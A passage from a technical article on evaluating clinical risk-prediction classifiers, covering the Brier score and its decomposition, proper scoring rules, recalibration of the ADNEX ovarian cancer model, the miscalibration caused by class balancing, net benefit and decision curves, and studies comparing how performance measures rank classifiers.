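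*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to work from 1966 but omits the factor of two. It also shows that log loss divides the loss at each *c* by *c*(1 − *c*), which gives more weight to situations where one error is far worse than the other. The weights are the same for every classifier, unlike those Hand found in the AUROC. However, weighting every cost ratio equally may not suit a particular clinic.

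The Brier score depends strongly on prevalence. A model that gives everyone the prevalence *p* scores *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.0099 at 1%. (The preprint by Van Calster and colleagues misprints the second figure as 0.09.) A model with a Brier score of 0.01 is therefore no better than this uninformative model if 1% of patients have the disease, even though the score looks excellent. The scaled Brier score adjusts for this by dividing the model's score by *p*(1 − *p*) and subtracting the result from 1. ADNEX has a Brier score of 0.133 and a scaled score of 0.47.

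### Splitting the Brier score

Take a group of patients who all have the same prediction *s*, and let *o* be the share of them with the disease. Their average squared error is (*s* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*). Averaging over all the groups gives

Brier score = average of (*s* − *o*)² − average of (*o* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the calibration error. The second, resolution, measures how far the groups' true risks differ from the prevalence. It lowers the score because a useful model separates high-risk from low-risk patients. The last term is the uncertainty in the outcome itself, which no model can change.

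The table applies the split to four models' predictions for the 1,000 patients. The third model predicts a probability of 70% for 500 patients and 10% for the other 500, and both figures are correct.

| Predictions | AUROC | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for the diseased, 20% for the healthy | 1 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 40% for everyone | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
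| 70% for one half, 10% for the other | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 100% for the diseased, 0% for the healthy | 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

The model that ranks perfectly but gives false probabilities has a barely better Brier score than the one that gives everyone 40%, and a worse score than a calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.81. Relabelling its 30% predictions as 100% and its 20% predictions as 0% would make them perfect. Relabelling can't fix the model that gives everyone 40%, because that model has no resolution. A Brier score alone doesn't show whether a model is poorly calibrated or lacks resolution.

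### Proper and improper measures

A measure is proper if no wrong set of probabilities can have a better expected value than the correct set, and improper if one can. A proper measure is strictly proper if every wrong set does worse, and semi-proper if some wrong sets do equally well.

The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose a patient's true risk is *r* and the model predicts *s*. With probability *r* the patient has the disease and the squared error is (1 − *s*)², and otherwise it is *s*². The expected error is

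*r*(1 − *s*)² + (1 − *r*)*s*² = (*s* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

The second term doesn't depend on the prediction, and the first is zero only when *s* = *r*. Any other prediction has a higher expected error, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Log loss is also strictly proper, because the derivative of its expected value is zero only at *s* = *r*.

If the absolute difference replaces the square, predicting the true risk generally no longer gives the lowest expected error. For a true risk *r* and a predicted risk *s*, the expected error becomes *r* + *s*(1 − 2*r*), which is lowest at *s* = 0 when *r* is below one half. If the true risk is 30%, predicting 30% gives an expected error of 0.42, while predicting zero gives 0.30. Flach considers this measure, the mean absolute error, almost never worth reporting.

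The AUROC is semi-proper, because dividing every predicted probability by 100 leaves it unchanged. The ECE is not strictly proper, although Van Calster and colleagues class it that way. In a large sample, a model that gives everyone the prevalence has an ECE of zero, just as the correct model does.

Accuracy counts both errors equally, so it is improper at a threshold of 10%. Patients with a true risk of 20% should be classified as positive, but four out of five of them don't have the disease. A model that understates their risk as 5% classifies them as negative and therefore gets higher accuracy.

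Van Calster and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They simulated 2,000 data sets with a prevalence of 30% and compared the true probabilities with ten distorted versions at a threshold of 10%. One version doubled every patient's log odds and then subtracted 1, so it predicted fewer than half of the cases that occurred. It still scored higher than the true probabilities on accuracy (0.71 against 0.41) and MCC (0.34 against 0.19). Its Brier score was worse (0.212 against 0.177), and slightly worse than that of a model that assigned every patient a probability equal to the prevalence.

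The problem disappears when the threshold matches the trade-off built into the measure. Accuracy is semi-proper at a threshold of 0.5, and balanced accuracy and Youden's index are semi-proper at a threshold equal to the prevalence. Van Calster and colleagues say the same of F1 as of balanced accuracy and Youden's index, but the matching threshold for F1 is half the highest achievable F1. In their simulation that threshold was 0.28, which was close to the prevalence of 0.30 by coincidence.

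### Recalibrating ADNEX

ADNEX underestimated risk, so Van Calster and colleagues corrected it with the logistic regression used to measure the slope. They replaced each woman's predicted log odds with *a* + *b* times that value. The table compares the model before and after this correction, again with a threshold of 10% for measures that need one. Log loss is per woman and is calculated from the published log-likelihoods.

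| Measure | Properness | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Strictly proper | 0.414 | 0.377 |
| Brier score | Strictly proper | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| AUROC | Semi-proper | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Accuracy | Improper | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| Balanced accuracy | Improper | 0.799 | 0.700 |
| Youden's index | Improper | 0.597 | 0.399 |
| Kappa | Improper | 0.592 | 0.392 |
| F1 | Improper | 0.818 | 0.756 |
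| MCC | Improper | 0.625 | 0.480 |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | Improper | 37 | 43 |

The AUROC could not change, because the correction keeps the women in the same order. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, can change it by giving the same probability to patients who are adjacent in that order. Log loss could not get worse, because the regression fits *a* and *b* by minimising it in these same 894 women. The regression estimates only two numbers from so many women, so the improvement is unlikely to be mostly overfitting, but new patients would give a fairer test.

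The classification measures changed because the higher probabilities put more women above 10%. The published sensitivity and specificity imply that recalibration increased the number of cancers found from 414 to 427 and the number of false alarms from 164 to 269, or about eight more false alarms for each additional cancer. A doctor who accepts nine false alarms per additional cancer would consider this a slight improvement, but six of the seven summary measures got worse, most of them by a lot.

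### What balancing the training data does

Developers often cause miscalibration when they try to correct for class imbalance. Before training a model on a rare disease, many alter the data so that half the patients are diseased. Random undersampling discards healthy patients until the groups are equal, and random oversampling duplicates diseased ones. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) adds artificial diseased patients. It picks a real diseased patient and one of several others with similar values, then creates a new patient at a random point on the line between them.

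Balancing the classes by undersampling or oversampling multiplies the ratio of diseased to healthy patients by (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the prevalence. Because the sampling is random, the ratio changes by this factor among every kind of patient, so a model that fits the new data well will overstate everyone's odds of disease by the same factor. At a prevalence of 1%, the factor is 99, and a patient whose true risk is 1% gets a prediction of 50%. The calibration intercept should then be −ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*].

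van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested the three methods with logistic regression. They used records of 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant, and ran simulations with 24 combinations of prevalence, sample size and number of predictors. Their intercepts are close to what the formula gives:

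| Data | Prevalence | Intercept from the formula | Intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| Ovarian tumours | 19% in training | −1.44 | −1.32 to −1.50 |
| Simulation | 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| Simulation | 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Without balancing, the calibration intercept for the ovarian models was about 0.05. Balancing did not improve the ranking, as the AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without it. In the simulations, the median AUROC was never higher after balancing, and undersampling often lowered it. With 2,500 patients and a prevalence of 1%, undersampling leaves about 50 patients to train on.

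The apparent benefit of balancing came from the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, the unbalanced ovarian models had a sensitivity of about 30% and a specificity of 96%. Balancing changed these to around 70% and 75%. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues got similar figures from the unbalanced models by lowering the threshold to 19%, the prevalence in the training data. The formula implies this, because balancing turns a risk equal to the prevalence into a prediction of 50%.

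Weighting the classes during training has the same effect as oversampling. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a 2025 systematic review, describes a suicide model whose developers gave people who died 124 times the weight of people who did not. If the model fits well, someone with a true risk of 0.8% would get a predicted risk of 50%.

### Can balancing ever help?

The distortion from balancing the classes is often reversible. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction and their consequences*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) derive a correction that converts the predictions back to the original prevalence. In their simulations and in data from a stroke trial, it generally improved calibration and left the AUROC unchanged. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also improved calibration by adjusting the intercept, but this can't correct the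 calibration slope, which SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, oversampling had pushed below 1. If balancing doesn't improve the ranking, there is little reason to distort the probabilities and then correct them.

Balancing has more mixed effects on more flexible algorithms. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) used simulated data to compare six algorithms, each trained with four kinds of balancing and with none. At a prevalence of 2%, logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.02 without balancing and 0.15 to 0.19 with it. But balancing helped support vector machines and, to a lesser extent, random forests rank patients by risk. In a few scenarios, these models were also slightly better calibrated than their unbalanced versions after the researchers adjusted the intercept. Random forests trained on oversampled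 data often stayed well calibrated in the simulations even without adjustment, but they overestimated risk in records from real intensive care patients.

In the broadest test on real data, *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients. AUROC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, while Brier scores rose by 0.029 to 0.080. In one model for undiagnosed diabetes, which affected 4% of people, undersampling left the AUROC at 0.83 but raised the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.184. Predicting a 4% risk for everyone would have given a Brier score of 0.038.

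Balancing raises the predicted probability of the rarer outcome. In the sepsis data, 93% of patients survived, so balancing made the models underestimate the probability of survival. The intercepts were about 2.5, as the formula predicts.

Undersampling clearly improved the AUROC of one model, a random forest predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, from 0.88 to 0.91. But the AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19 and the Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues tested only full balancing, so partial balancing might do less damage. One of their comparisons also looks unreliable. The model of cardiovascular death supposedly trained without balancing had an intercept of −3.30 and a Brier score of 0.201, although only about 3% of patients died. Balancing would produce figures like these, so that model may have included class weights.

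*Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance* is more favourable to resampling. In its case study, resampling significantly raised the AUROC of most algorithms and lowered the Brier score of all of them, although the models still overestimated risk. The article argues that such models can be useful when doctors only need to pick out patients at clearly high or low risk. The lower Brier scores are surprising, since overestimating risk usually raises them.

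Oversampling before dividing the data for cross-validation can produce such results by mistake, because copies of a patient, or synthetic patients based on them, can end up in both the training and the test data. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* demonstrates this with purely random data. The models appeared to perform much better than chance when SMOTE was applied before the split, but their AUROC was about 0.5 when it was applied correctly. In the real data sets, the same mistake made Brier scores look better by up to 0.184. This may not have happened in the favourable case study, but a reported gain from oversampling is hard to trust unless the authors state that they split the data first.

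## Does using the classifier lead to better decisions?

A doctor can't choose a treatment from a probability alone, even an accurate one. A woman with a 12% risk of ovarian cancer should have advanced surgery only if the possible benefit outweighs the harm of an operation she probably doesn't need. Any measure of whether a classifier improves such decisions has to include those benefits and harms.

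### What a threshold says about harm

Suppose ten women each have a 10% risk of cancer. If all ten have advanced surgery, on average one has cancer and nine have a needless operation. A surgeon who is indifferent between operating and not operating at this risk therefore considers finding one cancer worth nine needless operations. In general, using a threshold of *t* means accepting up to (1 − *t*)/*t* needless treatments per case found. For ADNEX, the doctors' range of 5% to 40% means accepting up to 19 needless operations per cancer found at the 5% threshold and up to 1.5 at the 40% threshold.

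These ratios apply to patients right at the threshold. Most women above it have a much higher risk, so at the 10% threshold ADNEX produced only 164 false alarms for 414 cancers found.

The best threshold depends on the costs of the two errors. As before, let the cost be *c* for a false positive and 1 − *c* for a false negative. For a patient with a true risk of *r*, the expected cost is *c*(1 − *r*) with treatment and (1 − *c*)*r* without it. The two are equal when *r* = *c*, so treating everyone with a risk of at least *c* minimises the total expected cost. If the model's probabilities are wrong, the best cutoff for them may differ from *c*.

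The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a hypothetical drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of patients a side effect as harmful as a heart attack. At a 10% risk of heart attack, the drug prevents as much harm as it causes, so 10% is the lowest sensible threshold. If the drug reduced the risk by a fifth, the lowest sensible threshold would be 5%.

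The best operating point on the ROC curve is where the slope equals [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [*c*/(1 − *c*)], the same formula as for the convex hull. With *c* = 0.1, the slope is 0.12 at the ADNEX prevalence of 49%, 0.44 at 20% and 11 at 1%. As the disease becomes rarer, the best operating point moves left to the steep part of the curve, even though the risk at which a doctor should act stays at 10%.

### The costs hidden in Youden's index

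Some researchers avoid stating how much worse one kind of error is than the other by choosing the threshold with the highest Youden's index. The index is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal, which is greatest where the slope is 1. Setting the slope to 1 in the formula gives *c* = *p*, so using this method means treating the prevalence as the right threshold. For ADNEX, the prevalence is 49%, higher than any threshold the doctors considered reasonable.

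*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that the relative weight Youden's index gives to missed cases and false alarms depends on prevalence. Smits invents a test with three possible cutoffs, which have the same sensitivities and specificities in two populations. Youden's index selects the middle cutoff in both. But using the index means treating a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm where 25% of people are diseased, and only a third as bad where 75% are. Smits doubts that an oncologist would judge a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men.

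He does see a use for the index in some health systems. A positive screening test for a rare disease may lead only to a doctor's appointment, so false alarms do little harm, while a positive test in a high-prevalence clinic may lead to an invasive procedure. The index's cost ratio could then be roughly right, but researchers can check this only by working out the costs, a step the index was supposed to let them skip.

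### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the threshold to put true and false positives on the same scale:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of patients. At a threshold of 10%, the weight is 1/9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive. The table applies this to the 894 women.

| Strategy | TP | FP | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced surgery if ADNEX gives 10% or more | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |
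| The same after recalibration | 427 | 269 | 0.444 |
| Advanced surgery for everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| Advanced surgery for no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The net benefit of ADNEX is 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.443, which is equivalent to finding 44 cancers per 100 women with no needless operations. The highest possible value is the prevalence, here 0.485. Recalibration raises net benefit slightly, although it lowered accuracy, F1 and MCC.

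Giving every woman advanced surgery would achieve most of the 0.443 net benefit, because nearly half the women have cancer and the threshold for operating is low. ADNEX adds only 0.014. The gain looks larger when expressed as operations avoided. ADNEX spares 296 women needless advanced surgery but misses 20 cancers. If each missed cancer cancels out nine of the operations avoided, the net reduction is 116 operations, or 13 per 100 women.

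### Reading a decision curve

Vickers and Elkin introduced the decision curve in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It plots net benefit against the threshold, with a line for each model, one for treating everyone and one for treating no one. The line for treating no one stays at zero. The line for treating everyone falls as the threshold rises, because each false positive counts for more, and crosses zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. In the ADNEX data, treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.46 at a threshold of 5% and 0.14 at 40%. Van Calster and colleagues found that the ADNEX line was above both of these lines throughout that range.

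Reading the graph means deciding which thresholds are reasonable, then seeing which strategy has the highest net benefit across them. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, 10% of men with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen have high-grade prostate cancer, and the usual practice is to biopsy them all. A statistical model with an AUROC of 0.79 has the highest net benefit unless the threshold is below 2% or 3%, when biopsying everyone is better. Few doctors would want a threshold that low, since a prostate biopsy is painful and can cause sepsis. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 needless biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancers. For a yes-or-no test with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%, the equivalent number of biopsies avoided is 27 per 100 men.

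Using the curve to choose the threshold is a common mistake. Points at different thresholds assume different harms, so comparing their heights doesn't show which threshold is right. *Survival analysis using machine learning in transplantation*, a tutorial, states that the threshold where net benefit peaks "can be considered the optimal threshold for decision-making". For a calibrated model, that peak is at a threshold of zero, where everyone is treated, because net benefit never rises as the threshold increases.

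### Expected cost when probabilities are wrong

Expected cost adds up the two kinds of error, each multiplied by its cost. With costs of 9 for a missed cancer and 1 for a false alarm, ADNEX at 10% has an expected cost of (9 × 20 + 164)/894, or 0.385 per woman. At a given threshold, this contains the same information as net benefit. In the notation used for Hand's argument, where L(*c*) is the loss per patient,

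net benefit = *p* − L(*c*)/(1 − *c*)

The two measures differ in how they usually set the threshold. Net benefit uses the threshold implied by the costs, here 10%, so it shows what happens if doctors take the model's probabilities at face value. Expected cost uses whichever threshold gives the lowest cost in the data. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues found a minimum expected cost of 0.355 at a threshold of 6%. This threshold is below 10% because the model underestimates risk. After recalibration, the best threshold was 15%, but the minimum expected cost was still 0.355.

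Miscalibration that leaves the patients in the same order therefore doesn't change the minimum expected cost. Dividing every ADNEX probability by ten would divide the best cutoff by ten and leave the minimum cost unchanged, but a doctor still using a 10% cutoff would miss nearly every cancer. Expected cost is more useful if a hospital will find its own cutoff before using the model, and net benefit is more useful if doctors will use the probabilities as they are. The minimum cost is also slightly too low when researchers use the same patients to choose the cutoff and calculate the cost.

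A cost curve shows the minimum for many combinations of costs and prevalence. Its horizontal axis is

*x* = (1 − *c*)*p* / [(1 − *c*)*p* + *c*(1 − *p*)]

The quantity *x* is the share of the total possible cost that comes from missed cases. Each threshold gives a straight line with height (1 − sensitivity) × *x* + false positive rate × (1 − *x*), and the classifier's cost curve follows the lowest of these lines at each *x*. Lower is better, unlike on a decision curve. At a prevalence of 49% and a cost ratio of nine to one, *x* is 0.89. ADNEX has a height of 0.07 there, against 0.11 for operating on everyone and 0.89 for operating on no one. A hospital with the same costs but a prevalence of 20% could use the same graph at *x* = 0.69, provided that sensitivity and specificity carry over.

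### A higher AUROC with a lower net benefit

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) compares several tests for a dangerous but easily treated condition, such as cancer that has spread to nearby lymph nodes, with a prevalence of 20%. One yes-or-no test has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and another has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. The last column of the table gives the average loss L(*c*) over thresholds from 5% to 20%, calculated from the paper's scenario.

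| Strategy | AUROC | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | at 10% | at 20% | Average loss, 5% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.725 | 0.410 | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 | 0.06 |
| Specific test | 0.725 | 0.140 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.09 |
| Calibrated model | 0.75 | 0.139 | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.072 | 0.08 |
| Same model, severely underestimating risk | 0.75 | 0.176 | 0.092 | 0.037 | 0.008 | 0.15 |
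| Treat everyone | 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treat no one | 0.50 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

The calibrated model has a higher AUROC than the sensitive test but a lower net benefit at all three thresholds. At the 5% threshold, a missed case counts as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease, the sensitive test finds 190 cases and raises 400 false alarms, so its net benefit is (190 − 400/19)/1,000, or 0.169. The model finds about 197 cases but raises about 706 false alarms, so its net benefit is 0.160. It raises more than 40 extra false alarms for each extra case it finds, which is more than twice the 19 that would be acceptable at this threshold.

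Miscalibration can also lower net benefit without changing AUROC. The fourth row has the same AUROC as the third, but its underestimated risks leave many diseased patients untreated. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, it would be better to treat everyone. Vickers and colleagues cite a study by Nam and colleagues in which a prostate biopsy model had a lower net benefit than biopsying all the men, because it underestimated their risk.

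### Does the Brier score measure clinical value?

Assel and colleagues chose a condition for which sensitivity clearly matters most, yet the specific test has a much better Brier score than the sensitive one. Treating no one also scores better than treating everyone. Part of the gap between the tests arises because this calculation treats a positive result as a predicted risk of 100% and a negative one as 0%. If the predicted risk is instead the actual share of patients with that result who have the disease, the scores are much closer, but the specific test still does better (0.117 against 0.139).

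The Brier score can also rank miscalibrated models in the opposite order from net benefit. A version of the model that overestimates risk has a worse Brier score than one that underestimates it (0.171 against 0.154), but a higher net benefit at a 5% threshold (0.158 against 0.148). Assel and Vickers (2025) make a similar case against F1 in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*. F1 is 0.48 for the sensitive test in the table and 0.59 for the specific one.

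Net benefit was bound to do well in this comparison because the scenarios specify which error is worse, and it is the only measure compared that takes this as an input. Assel and colleagues acknowledge that clinical judgement is "hardwired" into net benefit. They also accept the Brier score as a general measure of predictions and use it when developing models. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2026) similarly describes the score as a measure of how close predictions are to the true risks and advises researchers to report clinical utility as well.

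Flores and colleagues argue that the problem lies in the range of thresholds. The Brier score is twice the average loss over all values of *c* from 0 to 1, so most of its weight falls on thresholds that nobody would use for an easily treated cancer. They propose averaging only over a plausible range from *a* to *b*. This takes little extra work, because it is enough to replace any prediction below *a* with *a* and any above *b* with *b*. If *s*′ is the resulting prediction and *y*′ is the outcome (0 or 1) treated in the same way, then

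average loss from *a* to *b* = [average of (*y* − *s*′)² − average of (*y* − *y*′)²] / [2(*b* − *a*)]

In the last column of the table, where thresholds are limited to 5% to 20%, the sensitive test comes first and the calibrated model second, as they do for net benefit at 5%. The only change in order is that the specific test moves ahead of treating everyone, which does badly at the higher thresholds. Flores and colleagues report the same exception, although their version of the table contains errors. It gives the calibrated model a worse Brier score than the model that underestimates risk, which is practically impossible in a million simulated patients.

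They also tested the idea on breast cancer data. Guidelines differ on how high a woman's risk should be before she takes the preventive drug tamoxifen, with suggested thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. A model they had adjusted for a 2% threshold had a worse Brier score than ordinary logistic regression (0.0415 against 0.0263) and a slightly lower AUROC (0.591 against 0.601). But within the disputed range, its bounded Brier score was about 18% lower. The result comes from a single data set, and all the models ranked women poorly, but it shows that restricting the range of thresholds can change which model scores better.

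The restricted score meets Assel and colleagues' main objection because it counts only clinically reasonable thresholds, as they think it should. Researchers still disagree about whether to average at all. Flores and colleagues argue that averaging net benefit is inconsistent when patients disagree about side effects, because it gives every true positive the same value, even though treatment is worth less to someone who finds it a heavy burden. Their own average avoids this by fixing the harm of untreated disease and varying the burden of treatment. Vickers and colleagues would rather not average. If the best strategy changes within the reasonable range, they conclude that the model is unproven or useful only for patients with certain preferences. An average would hide that change, but it gives developers a way to choose between models whose curves cross.

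### Criticisms of net benefit

One objection is that the threshold is subjective. Vickers and colleagues reply that a model can't guide decisions without a threshold, because nobody could say whether a predicted risk of 40% called for a biopsy. People also don't have to agree on a threshold if one model has the highest net benefit across the whole range, because patients with different preferences can all use that model. Assel and colleagues concede a harder problem, which is that treatment may help some patients more than others for reasons unrelated to preference. Net benefit counts a cancer found in a healthy 50-year-old the same as one found in a frail 85-year-old who may gain little from surgery.

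Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, distinguish net benefit for treated patients from net benefit for untreated ones. The second counts true negatives and subtracts false negatives, with each false negative weighted by (1 − *t*)/*t*. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44 for treated patients and 0.13 for untreated ones. The choice of measure affects how impressive the model sounds but not which strategy is better, because at any one threshold it changes only the scale of the differences between strategies.

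Limited resources are a more serious difficulty. ADNEX recommends advanced surgery for 578 of the 894 women, and a hospital without the capacity for that many operations can't achieve the net benefit in the table. If it can treat only *K* patients, the harm ratio no longer affects which model is best. With *K* treated and *N* diseased patients, there are *K* − TP false positives and *N* − TP false negatives, so the total cost is

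*c*(*K* − TP) + (1 − *c*)(*N* − TP) = *cK* + (1 − *c*)*N* − TP

Only TP differs between models. Flores and colleagues show that the best model is the one with the most cases among its *K* highest scores.

In decision theory, any gain in net benefit is worth having, but only if using the model has no drawbacks. To account for drawbacks, Vickers and colleagues suggest subtracting a "test harm" from the model's net benefit. This is one divided by the largest number of patients researchers would be willing to test to find one case, if the test were perfect. ADNEX's lead of 0.014 over operating on everyone disappears if that number is below about 69 women. An ultrasound scan that the women would have anyway easily passes this check, but a risky or expensive test might not.

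The most contested point is how statistical uncertainty should affect the decision. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected benefit even if the difference isn't significant, just as someone hurrying home should take the bus route that has been faster on average. This is reasonable when both options are equally easy to adopt, but a hospital that introduces a new model has to pay for it and train staff. Vickers and colleagues accept that a confidence interval also helps show whether more research is needed. To decide this, Vickers et al. (2023) recommend value-of-information analysis, which estimates how much decisions would improve with more data.

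Comparing the net benefits of two strategies requires an interval for the difference between them, as with two AUROCs from the same patients. Van Calster and colleagues give an interval of 0.411 to 0.475 for ADNEX's net benefit alone, which includes the 0.428 for operating on everyone. The two strategies may still be distinguishable, because nearly all of the interval's width comes from chance variation in how many of the women had cancer, which raises or lowers both net benefits together.

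Net benefit also assumes that doctors follow the model and that there is one yes-or-no decision to make. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) extends it to decisions with a continuous range of options. But net benefit calculated only from predictions and diagnoses can't show whether doctors would act on the results, or whether patients would be healthier if they did. Vickers and colleagues recommend a full decision analysis, with separate estimates of benefits, harms and costs, when the curves don't give a clear answer.

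## How often do measures rank classifiers differently?

Most of the disagreements described so far come from examples chosen to illustrate them. Tests A and B have equal AUROCs by design, and the ADNEX data cover one recalibration of one model. These examples show that two measures can rank classifiers in opposite orders, but they are too selective to show how often this happens. To estimate the frequency, researchers train many classifiers on many data sets, rank them by each measure and check how closely the rankings match.

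### Comparing two rankings

The usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the classifiers in the same order and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. With *n* classifiers, and *d* for the difference between a classifier's two ranks,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Two measures can be highly correlated and still rank different classifiers first. If they rank six classifiers identically except that the first and second change places, their Spearman correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94.

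Huang and Ling (2005) compared accuracy with the AUROC by counting pairs of classifiers. Consistency is the share of pairs ranked in the same order, among the pairs that both measures score differently. Discriminancy is the number of pairs that only the first measure scores differently, divided by the number that only the second does.

Six patients, three of them diseased, are enough to show both. There are 20 ways to order the diseased and healthy patients by score, which make 190 pairs of orderings. If the top three patients always test positive, the pairs divide as follows:

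| AUROC and accuracy | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same order | 113 |
| Opposite order | 1 |
| Only the AUROC differs | 62 |
| Only accuracy differs | 4 |
| Both tied | 10 |

The consistency is 113/114, or 0.99, and the discriminancy of the AUROC relative to accuracy is 62/4, or 15.5. The AUROC almost never ranks classifiers in the opposite order from accuracy here, but it separates many that accuracy leaves tied. High discriminancy isn't always useful, though, because adding a tiny random number to each accuracy would break every tie without showing which classifier was better.

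### Eighteen measures on thirty data sets

Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Modroiu (2009), in *An experimental comparison of performance measures for classification*, compared 18 measures. Five use only the predicted classes: accuracy, kappa, F1 averaged over the classes, and the arithmetic mean (balanced accuracy, when there are two classes) and geometric mean of the accuracy within each class. Four are versions of the AUROC that differ only when there are more than two classes, and two combine the AUROC with the predicted probabilities. The other seven, which include the Brier score, log loss and two measures of calibration, use the probabilities directly.

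Ferri and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier, including naive Bayes and boosted decision trees, on 30 public data sets of 80 to 5,000 cases. Half the data sets had two classes and the rest had more. Repeating five-fold cross-validation 20 times gave 600 results per data set, or 18,000 in total. They calculated the rank correlations within each data set and then averaged them, so that differences between easy and hard data sets would not affect the result.

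| | Kappa | F1 (class average) | Balanced accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Kappa | | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| F1 (class average) | | | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Balanced accuracy | | | | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| AUROC | | | | | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Brier score | | | | | | 0.63 |

If two measures' values are roughly normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.98 means they put about 6% of pairs of classifiers in opposite orders. The share is about 15% at a correlation of 0.88, 25% at 0.70 and 36% at 0.40. By this estimate, accuracy and kappa rarely order a pair differently, while accuracy and the AUROC do so for about one pair in four.

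These shares are only a rough guide to how often a researcher would choose a different classifier. Each data set's 600 results appear to include differences between folds as well as between classifiers. A fold with difficult cases worsens most measures at once, so part of the correlation between measures comes from the folds, not the classifiers.

Ferri and colleagues also grouped the measures, using 1 minus the correlation as the distance between them. At a distance of 0.1, the AUROCs form one cluster, the five verdict-based measures a second, and the simpler probability measures and the two hybrids a third. The Brier score, log loss and the two calibration measures each stand alone. The calibration measures have a rank correlation of only 0.29 with each other, so which of two models appears better calibrated can depend heavily on which one researchers use.

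### The 2004 comparison and the problem of log loss

Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil published a similar study, *Data mining in metric space*, in 2004. They used nine measures and seven fairly large two-class data sets, but a much greater variety of learning methods. Besides calculating correlations, they drew a map on which similar measures lie close together. Ferri and colleagues avoided such maps because the measures differ along more than two basic dimensions. They also criticise some of the 2004 experiments for using distances between measures, because these distances require rescaling the measures and are very sensitive to outliers.

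The two experiments largely agree, except about log loss. Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil found that it correlated strongly with the Brier score, whereas Ferri and colleagues later found a correlation of 0.63. Ferri and colleagues suspect that the programs treated predictions of zero differently. Log loss is infinite if a patient with a predicted risk of zero has the disease, so they replaced zero with 0.00001. With logarithms to base 2, such a mistake gives a loss of 16.6, while a prediction of 50% gives a loss of 1. In a test fold of 20 patients, one such mistake therefore adds 0.83 to the average. The ranking by log loss of classifiers that make these predictions can depend on the arbitrary constant that replaces zero.

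Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil also proposed a measure that combines several others and lies near the centre of their map. Its central position is weak evidence in its favour, because a combination of measures usually correlates well with its components. They also drew conclusions about which families of algorithms do best on which measures, but Ferri and colleagues object that each family has hundreds of variants, some tuned for accuracy and others for the AUROC or the Brier score.

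### Balanced and imbalanced data

In the 2009 experiment, correlations between measures were much lower in imbalanced data sets than in balanced ones. The five verdict-based measures were almost interchangeable in balanced data but less so in imbalanced data. This is partly because, with two classes of equal size, balanced accuracy equals accuracy and kappa equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so all three rank classifiers identically.

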